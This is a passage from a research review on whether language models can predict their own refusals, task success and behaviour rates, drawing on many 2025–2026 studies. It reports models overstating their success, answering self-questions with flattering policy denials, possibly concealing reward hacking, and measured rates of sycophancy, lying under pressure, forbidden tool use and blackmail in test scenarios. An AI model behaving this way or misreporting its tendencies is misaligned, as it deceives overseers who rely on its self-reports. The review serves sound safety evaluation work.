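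Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a different criticism of two experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The input words alone were enough to predict these labels, so a model could succeed without reading its own internal state. Singh and colleagues showed this by training probes (simple linear classifiers) on the words before any layer had processed them. The probes did as well as the models or better. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B got 48% of the labels right in one experiment, while a probe that saw only two names from each prompt got 57%. This doesn't prove that the models relied on the words. In the other experiment, when the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost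 to the level of always guessing the most common label.

None of this overturns the results of Binder and colleagues. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated response from the prompt. They deny that it would be introspection in a stronger sense, which requires an internal state that represents another of the model's states instead of merely using it. They compare it with judging whether a film review is positive, which also depends on internal states but isn't called introspection. A forecast doesn't need the stronger kind of introspection, because if the model correctly works out that it would say "Fuji", the forecast is right whether or not anything in the model represents that computation as its own.

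Singh and colleagues also single out a study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 invented people, such as between two condos or two refrigerators. They gave each person random weights for five attributes. The training data included thousands of choices but not the weights. In a separate session, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights that drove the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the same models could not guess the weights.

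That result is closer to a behavior rate than the second letter of an animal's name is, because a weight affects many choices. But the model may not be inspecting its decision process at all. Singh and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning could have stored a fact about the model's preferences that the model later recalls. Such a fact could still support good forecasts as long as it stays true.

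*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behavior more than another model's explanation did, even when that other model was stronger. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, so access to a hidden chain of reasoning can't fully explain it. But the other explanations came from models in different families, so similarity may be the cause here too. The models also gave their explanations after the behavior, so these were not self-forecasts.

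The evidence on privileged access is mixed, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and much depends on what the model has to predict. *Would this change your answer?* reports no advantage in forecasts about edited prompts. Earlier results on whether models can predict the correctness of their own answers are mixed but mostly positive, according to Binder and colleagues.

Whether a model has privileged access also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has strict privileged access to something only if an outsider who knows just its inputs and outputs can't reliably recover it. By that standard, a model never has strict privileged access to its behavior rate, because anyone who can run the model enough times can estimate the rate from the outputs. The model can only have an advantage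 over outsiders who have too few runs, or none on the prompt in question.

Temperature affects every rate a model might forecast, but the model appears unable to detect its own setting. Aoki and colleagues describe results from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, in which models judged the temperature at which they had written a sentence. Whatever the real setting, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. Another model judged the temperature just as well from the same text. This is expected because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. To forecast a rate, a model therefore has to be told the temperature or assume one. If it assumes the wrong one, even a perfect self-simulation could give the wrong rate.

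### Detecting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model can notice a concept inserted into its activations, a different ability that often comes up in the same debate. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt to get a pattern associated with capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a new conversation, told the model that a researcher might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials.

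When a model reports an injected concept, it is describing a present internal state, which the researcher planted and can therefore check. A self-forecast is about text the model hasn't written yet, and the researcher checks it by running the prompt. A model could notice every injected concept and still be unable to predict how often it would refuse a request. It could also forecast correctly by simulating itself, without ever noticing an injection.

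A simpler explanation for the detection result is also possible: the models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that someone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections at rates better than chance, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even with a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this check on the version of Claude that Lindsey tested, because outsiders have no access to it.

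### Forecasting a conclusion before reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A single pass can't simulate all of it, but a model might still anticipate the conclusion. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, selected from 750 because three other models disagreed about them. Each model gave three pairs of probabilities. The first was how likely it thought it was to take each action, answering without reasoning. The second was its forecast, also made without reasoning, of the probabilities it would give after thinking step by step. The third was the probabilities it gave after actually doing so.

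They measured the distance between two pairs of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the pair stated after reasoning and q is the pair under test, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence between the probability pairs p and q is zero when they are identical and grows as q puts less weight on outcomes that p makes likely. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecast was on average much closer to the final probabilities than the immediate judgment was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has some access to where its reasoning will lead.

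An invented example shows why this doesn't follow from the comparison alone.

| Pair of probabilities | Action A | Action B | Divergence from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated after reasoning | 65% | 35% | 0 |
| Immediate judgment | 90% | 10% | 0.227 |
| Forecast | 70% | 30% | 0.006 |
| Always "50%" | 50% | 50% | 0.046 |

Always answering "50%" also beats the immediate judgment by a wide margin, though it contains no information about the model or the dilemma. If reasoning tends to make a model's numbers less extreme, any prompt that makes the model more cautious will bring those numbers closer to the final answer. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that the forecasting prompt made Qwen3 32B spread its attention more evenly over the text. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. That would improve the answer without giving the model any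 information about itself.

Naphade and colleagues also found that, on the dilemmas and three other kinds of task, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This happened without fine-tuning, so self-prediction may depend less on special training than the earlier experiments suggested. But the models predicting another model had no records of its behavior, whereas Binder and colleagues provided thousands. Also, a model that reports its own view of a dilemma will predict its own answer better than the answer of a model with a different view, and the researchers had picked dilemmas on which models disagree.

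Another limitation of the dilemma test is that its "actual" outcome was the probabilities models stated after reasoning, and nobody counted which action they chose. Those probabilities may differ from behavior rates, since a model that ends its reasoning with "65% for A" might choose A in every run if it had to pick one.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a gap between the distribution GPT-4o described and the answers it gave. They told the model to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and ran the prompt 200 times at temperature 1. It chose A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs.

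The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, always choosing A when its target probability is 70% gives an error of 0.3. Over five tasks, the average error was at least 0.43 for each of the eight prompts that asked for one choice per run, including prompts that pointed out the bias or told the model to reason step by step. For the two prompts that asked for a description, the average error was 0.03.

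Raising the temperature can't fix this, because the probabilities are too lopsided. For some targets, the gap between the two most likely tokens was more than 14 natural-log units, or odds of more than a million to one. Temperature divides that gap. Reaching odds of 70 to 30, a gap of about 0.85, would take a temperature near 17, and OpenAI's API allows at most 2. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes the problem worse. Qwen2.5 7B's average error rose from 0.20 to 0.54 with this training.

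The descriptions were not self-forecasts, though. In the A-and-B task, the prompt stated the target, so the model had to do little more than read it. In another test, GPT-4o used its knowledge about people to estimate how Americans had answered survey questions, and one direct estimate was about twice as accurate as the combined answers of 100 simulated respondents. Jang and colleagues did not ask the model how often it would choose A itself, so their results don't show whether it would have said 70% or 100%.

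They do show that a model can state a sensible distribution unrelated to its behavior. The collapse onto one answer isn't universal, since the models that Binder and colleagues tested gave second and third choices often enough to measure. But where it happens, a model that repeats the 70% in its instructions when asked about its own behavior will be 30 points off. Counting the model's choices over a few runs would reveal the error, but comparing its answer with another of its statements would not.

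## Can a model predict when it will refuse and when it will fail?

Language models predict their own refusals much better than their own failures. In the main study of refusals, the best model's forecasts were right 95.7% of the time. On hard programming tasks, models' forecasts of their success rates were far too high and barely distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Part of the gap arises because most requests in the refusal study were easy to predict. The rest arises because a refusal depends only on what the model writes, while success also depends on whether what it writes is correct.

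### Forecasting refusals

Gondil's 300 requests cover ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels of harm. Level 1 requests are educational questions, and level 5 requests come from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Each request also has two paraphrases, so every model received 900 prompts. The model first forecast whether it would refuse each prompt and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the prompt again in a fresh context. An automated classifier sorted the responses into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and Gondil counted the first two as refusals.

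| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion | ECE | Accuracy on mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 78–79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 66–69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 56–67% |

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative criterion means the model predicts refusal too readily. Mixed requests are those the model refused in some phrasings and answered in others.

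The models erred in different directions. Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that didn't happen and missed 3 that did, while GPT-5.2 predicted 45 that didn't happen and missed 55 that did. Llama predicted refusal 31% of the time on requests that it answered in every phrasing, but its d′ and criterion imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, so the exact size of its bias is uncertain. The hardest topics also differed between models. Both Claude models were at least 98.9% accurate on hate speech, which was GPT-5.2's worst topic at 82.2%.

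These scores depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. The question "Will you refuse?" doesn't specify which definition the researcher will use, so some of a model's errors may come from a difference in definitions.

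### How much of this is self-knowledge?

Gondil didn't test any outside predictor, so the results show that the forecasts were accurate but not that the models had privileged access. The published scores imply that Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the prompts, so even a baseline that always predicted "comply" would have been right about 75% of the time.

A better rule is to predict refusal at harm levels 4 and 5 and compliance below that. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If the models also refused everything at level 5 and answered everything at levels 1 and 2, this rule would be right about 93% of the time, which matches Sonnet 4's accuracy but falls short of Sonnet 4.5's. The estimate is rough because refusal rates at each level differ between models, but it suggests that an outsider who can judge how harmful a request is could predict most refusals.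 Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong 9% of the time at level 3, so always predicting compliance there would have been more accurate.

Mixed requests are a harder test. A forecaster that always named the more common outcome would be right on two of the three phrasings, or 67%. GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did worse on the requests it mostly answered. The Claude models beat that 67% by roughly 10 points, which was possible only if their forecasts changed with the wording in the same way as their behavior. But each Claude model had only 32 to 38 mixed requests, so these accuracies have a sampling error of about 4 points.

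Gondil's finding that refusals are rarely ambiguous is also weakly supported, because it rests on only three responses per request. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time whatever the phrasing, all three responses will still agree in a quarter of cases, making the request look consistent. A request with a true refusal rate of 10% will look mixed 27% of the time. The mixed group therefore includes some nearly consistent requests and misses some uncertain ones.

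Larsen's 20 runs per request give a better estimate for four smaller models. With partial refusals counted as refusals, as in Gondil's study, an average of 11.4% of harmful requests were refused in some runs but not in others. Larsen also found that an outsider can partly predict which requests will be unstable in this way from features such as their length and the number of words like "bomb" or "hack". The predictor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unstable request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

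Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly. Jordan needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would refuse at least once in four tries. When Opus 5 wrote questions that it expected to find hard to answer, 22.5% met this standard, compared with 70% when another model wrote them after seeing examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered. However, the comparison was unequal because only the other model had a record of Opus 5's behavior. The success rate of the example-based approach also fell to 22.8% when Jordan made every question cover a different combination of subject and accusation. In addition, inventing a question near the boundary between refusing and answering is a different skill from judging one that someone else has written.

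### Routing by confidence

Gondil proposes routing forecasts by confidence rating, which means accepting the ones a model is sure of and sending the others to a person. The table shows the results of accepting only forecasts with the top rating of 5. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Share with top confidence | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
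| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 76.3% | about 94% |

Sending Sonnet 4.5's low-confidence forecasts to a reviewer would mean checking about 130 of the 900 and would catch roughly two-thirds of the errors. The same approach would help little with GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors with top confidence. It would be counterproductive for Llama, whose most confident forecasts were the least accurate. A developer would therefore have to check a model's confidence against its behavior before relying on that confidence. Even then, high confidence means only that the forecast is probably right, and the model may be correctly forecasting that it will comply with a request it should refuse.

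### Refusals in real conversations

A forecast of how a model will respond at the start of a conversation may not hold later in it. Jordan gave nine models 60 delicate questions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems, either alone or after a harmless factual question on the same subject. Asking the harmless question first made every model less likely to answer the delicate one, by 17.8 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that telling a model about the user, for example that the user is an assistant in a children's homework program, rarely turns an answer into a refusal.

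Some refusals don't come from the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a case in which Microsoft's Azure service blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before OpenAI's o4-mini could respond. A model can't predict such a block unless it knows about the filter. The paper also asks models to state their refusal rules for whole categories of harm. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stated that it would refuse all requests for content depicting or promoting sexual violence, however the user framed them. This amounts to a forecast of a 100% refusal rate, which a single compliant response would disprove.

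### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Research on forecasting success began with factual questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". With q as the fraction of correct answers and p as the model's prediction, the average penalty per copy was

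−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals q, so the best prediction for that question is 67%. The model gave its prediction through an extra numerical output that the researchers added to the network. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gains.

For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating questions it mostly got right from the others was as follows.

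| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model learned to forecast its success on familiar kinds of question, but after training on trivia alone, its probabilities for other tasks were often badly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. Its forecasts did change sensibly with new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the forecast rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

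A model could do all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text. Model A's forecasts averaged 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only model B answered correctly. Model B showed a similar gap in the other direction, so the forecasts contained a little information specific to each model. When the researchers swapped the training records, B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85), but A had no advantage in predicting itself.

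Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for the same information in newer models' activations. They trained some probes to predict whether a model would get a question right from its own activations before it answered, and others to predict the same outcome from a different model's activations on the same question. Over complete test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that one model will succeed usually predicts that another will too.

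When Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's activations did. In a version that included a larger 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three factual tests. There was no advantage in mathematics. This may be because factual success depends on which facts a particular model has stored, whereas a hard calculation tends to be hard for all models. Selecting disagreements probably exaggerates the advantage, since any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed now leads to the wrong prediction. But this selection shouldn't produce an advantage if the activations contained nothing specific to each model. The probes show that the information exists inside the network, but they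 don't show that the model can use it in a forecast.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses games to test whether models can use such information, without asking them for a probability. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can predict its own errors should hand over the questions it would get wrong. After controlling for surface clues such as topic and question length, Ackerman found a partial correlation of at most 0.3 between a model's decision to answer and its earlier success on the question, across 17 models and four sets of questions.

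Models often relied on misleading clues when deciding which questions to delegate. Several handed questions with numerical answers to a teammate more often, even though they were better than average at those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some of the weak results may reflect a bias against delegating, since OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves.

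Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict what its own answer will be. The model sees a question from an earlier test, but not the answer it gave, and must answer differently because that answer was supposedly wrong. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have, after adjusting for changes that also occurred with a neutral prompt. For three OpenAI models, Ackerman ruled out random guessing, picking implausible answers and adding noise as explanations. None of these models was specially trained to predict its own behavior, so this is modest evidence that some self-simulation happens without such training.

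### Overconfidence about coding tasks

The most consistent finding on programming tasks is that models are overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception, improving with each successive model.

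The researchers then tested whether experience of failure helps. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 if the model solved a task and costing $1 if it failed. With a success probability of p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a contract is worth accepting only if p is above 50%. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn about nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

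By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned almost nothing. But even Sonnet barely improved at predicting which tasks it could solve. It mostly became more cautious, and its stated probabilities stayed too high. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so inaccurate forecasts hurt their results more than poor decisions did.

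Their last experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of multi-step software problems. After each step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so their ability to tell the two apart first improved and then fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling them apart. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

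*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the code but not run it. After the attempt, it could also read the proposed solution.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
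|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Only the estimates made before the attempt are self-forecasts. They distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the later estimates did, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing copy too confident. Estimates usually fell during the attempt, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise in the Sonnet models. But they fell about equally in successful and failed attempts, so the drop did little to distinguish the two.

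Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates equally for good and bad solutions. A statistical correction to the original estimates improved calibration far more, cutting the calibration error to 0.01, but it doesn't help identify which solutions are wrong. For Claude and Gemini, searching for bugs may also have helped them tell good solutions from bad ones, but the evidence is weak.

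These gaps depend partly on how low the success rates were. A model that solves 90% of its tasks can't overestimate its success rate by more than 10 points. As models solve more of a fixed set of tasks, their overconfidence may shrink even if they become no better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

### Training agents to forecast long tasks

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5 7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The tasks included household chores in a text-based game and shopping on a simulated website. The training rewarded each stated probability according to its Brier score against the final outcome. On recorded attempts, the training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the type of task.

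Much of that gain doesn't require self-knowledge. An attempt that has taken many steps is more likely to be failing, and a predictor using only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. With the effect of both removed, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5.

When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts at the household tasks, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but AUROC in the first few steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. The agent mostly learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Every attempt at a task starts from the same situation, so at the first step much of what separates success from failure has not happened yet.

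*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that research a question over many steps. How confident or uncertain an agent seems early on doesn't reliably predict whether it will find the answer, because agents often abandon one line of search for another.

### Why success is harder to predict than refusal

To forecast a refusal, a model needs to know only what it would write. To forecast success, it also needs to know whether each possible response would be correct:

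P(success) = Σ P(response) × P(response is correct)

A model that can predict its own answer may still be unable to predict whether that answer is correct. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia because it falsely believes Sydney is the capital. Even if it could predict its answer perfectly, the same belief would make the answer look right, so it would forecast success with near certainty and fail every time. This problem remains even if the model is honest and isn't deliberately underperforming.

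For a programming task, correctness can depend on tests and parts of the code that the model hasn't seen. Small errors in estimating the chance of success at each step also compound over many steps. If an agent needs 20 steps in a row to go right and each has a 95% chance, it will succeed 36% of the time. If it estimates the chance at 98% per step, it will forecast 67%. An overestimate of 3 points per step therefore produces a gap of 31 points, almost as large as those that Kaddour and colleagues measured.

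The difficulty of the test cases also matters. Converting d′ to AUROC puts the results on one scale. If forecasts follow the bell-curve model behind d′, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. GPT-5.2's d′ of 2.40 for refusals corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96, far above the 0.62 that the related GPT-5.2-Codex reached when it forecast its success on software tasks before attempting them. But on borderline requests, which GPT-5.2 usually answered and sometimes refused, Gondil found a d′ of only 0.51, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, about as poor as GPT-5.2-Codex's.

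## Can a model predict how often it will act in a certain way across many situations?

Language models are poor at forecasting how often they would do something across a class of situations, and most of their accuracy seems to come from general knowledge of AI assistants. The main evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who compared models' forecasts with their measured behavior on nine tests. The correlation averaged 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situations and 0.24 when it could read the exact test questions, but asking the model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, predicted its behavior just as well.

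### From a question to a score

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-size models and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with reasoning off and with a little reasoning, and counted these as separate entries because reasoning can change behavior, which made twelve entries in total. In each test, they measured how often the model showed a behavior under several conditions and asked it to forecast the rate in each one.

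| Test | Behavior counted | Conditions scored |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct exam answer when the user objects | 23 exam subjects |
| Capability | Answers an exam question correctly | 23 exam subjects |
| Reward hacking | Picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 exam subjects |
| DiscrimEval | Favors one demographic group over another for a loan, job or parole | 33 pairings of topic and group |
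| MASK | Asserts something it doesn't believe when a prompt pressures it to | 9 pairings of topic and prompt style |
| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 task scenarios |
| Airline policy | Makes a booking change that company policy forbids | 7 tasks |
| Airline transfer | Hands the customer to a human agent | 7 tasks |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets a person die | 24 fictional scenarios |

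Suppose that in the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B answers 15 of the 20 law questions correctly and gives up 6 of those answers when the user objects. Its measured rate for law is then 6 out of 15, or 40%.

In separate sessions, the researchers describe this kind of exchange and ask the model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. They also ask how often a capable AI assistant would. In Blandfort and Pawar's example, Llama answered 0% to both questions. To get a better-informed forecast, the researchers show the model each exam question with the user's objection and ask for the probability that it would change its answer. They average these probabilities over the 20 questions to get the model's forecast for the subject.

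The researchers then correlated the forecasts with the measured rates across all 23 subjects. Llama's self-report was 0% for every subject, so it scored zero. The forecast based on the exact questions scored 0.20, and the cross-model mean, which uses only other models' measured behavior, scored 0.37.

The full study compares fifteen forecasting methods. With so many combinations of method, model and test, some would score well by chance. Blandfort and Pawar therefore tuned the methods on one set of conditions, wrote down 13 expected results, and then scored the forecasts for the remaining conditions once. Nine results came out as expected and one partly did. The precaution mattered for one of the three failures, where the models seemed to have noticeable self-knowledge about PropensityBench and exam accuracy on the first set of conditions but not on the second.

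### What the forecasts track

The correlations below are averages over the models. The first column also averages over the tests.

| Basis of the forecast | All tests | Sycophancy | PropensityBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Exact questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
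| Exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Exact questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Cross-model mean of measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Seeing test questions clearly improved the forecasts, though even with the exact questions the typical forecast reached less than a third of its noise ceiling. When Blandfort and Pawar explained how a test worked without showing any questions, the forecasts didn't improve.

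Giving a model a record of its past behavior also improved its predictions, but the record helped other models predict that behavior at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models under test, reached a correlation of 0.28 using the records, while the tested models reached only 0.19 using their own. Better reading skill can't fully explain this, because when six models each read the records of all six, the correlation was 0.24 for their own records and 0.25 for the others'. Having produced a record therefore gave a model no advantage in using it.

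The generic-agent question gives the same result. Asking about "you" instead of "capable AI agents in general" changed the correlation by −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03. Any average advantage that self-knowledge gives the first-person question is probably small.

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior even better, with a correlation of 0.35, though averaging gives it an advantage. When forecasts were scored one model at a time, they correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. This difference of 0.02 is too small to mean much, especially since answers about agents in general showed a similar difference.

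After removing what the cross-model mean predicts, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behavior (interval 0.05 to 0.20), which accounts for roughly 1% of the remaining variation. This correlation could come from self-knowledge or from general clues in the questions. It came mainly from DiscrimEval and sycophancy, and was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and test. Self-reports based on a description alone added nothing detectable.

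### Denial and flattery

PropensityBench shows most clearly how a self-report can be uninformative even when it is true. All twelve entries said they would essentially never use the forbidden tool. Three of them, Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and both versions of GPT-5.5, were correct in every test condition. The other nine used the tool about 42% of the time on average. Since the safe and unsafe models gave the same answer, it couldn't be used to distinguish them.

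Models also give more favorable answers to first-person questions than to generic ones. The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above or below the measured rate when models had only a description.

| Test | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
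| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 |

Some differences look off by a point because of rounding. On the six tests where a high rate means bad behavior, the first-person forecast was 15 points lower on average, and 9 points lower with the exact questions. It was higher on the capability test, where a high rate is good, so the models weren't just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

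A flattering answer isn't always less accurate, though. On reward hacking, the first-person forecasts were close to the measured average, while the generic ones were far too high. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less protected against chance findings than the 13 planned comparisons.

Models often answered first-person questions with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", instead of an estimate. For 27% of the exact questions, the first-person answer was exactly zero and the generic answer was not, while the reverse happened for only 3%. The ranking of conditions also differed between the two versions, so the generic answer isn't just the first-person answer with the bias removed.

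Models can deny bad behavior more strongly when it is described more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast of its own reward hacking was 75% when the description was vague, but fell to 0% when the description specified that the behavior meant choosing a wrong answer for points. This could be a trained style of answering or deliberate concealment, and the change in forecasts isn't enough to tell which.

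### Other ways of getting an answer

If models know their tendencies but avoid admitting them, a less direct question might help. Blandfort and Pawar tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing topics. The model sees a list of behaviors and states only how many it would do, and the researchers compare its answers with and without the sensitive behavior on the list. On the four tests where they tried this, the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' actual behavior. Asking in slang and adding that models do the behavior all the time raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation on PropensityBench from zero to 0.47, but it didn't work for other models.

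Paired comparisons worked better than direct questions. The model reads two situations and chooses the one in which it would be more likely to take the action. Its choices over many pairs rank the situations without requiring it to state an incriminating rate. The average correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the direct question, even though neither version included the exact test questions. On PropensityBench, where direct questions produced only denials, the correlation for paired comparisons was 0.21.

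This ranking may still reflect general knowledge about AI agents. Asking for a rate among AI agents in general also beat the direct question, with a correlation of 0.16, so Blandfort and Pawar think much of the signal isn't specific to the model. A paired comparison about agents in general would test this directly, but the published results don't include one. A tester could use the ranking to decide which situations to examine first, but not to estimate how often the behavior would occur.

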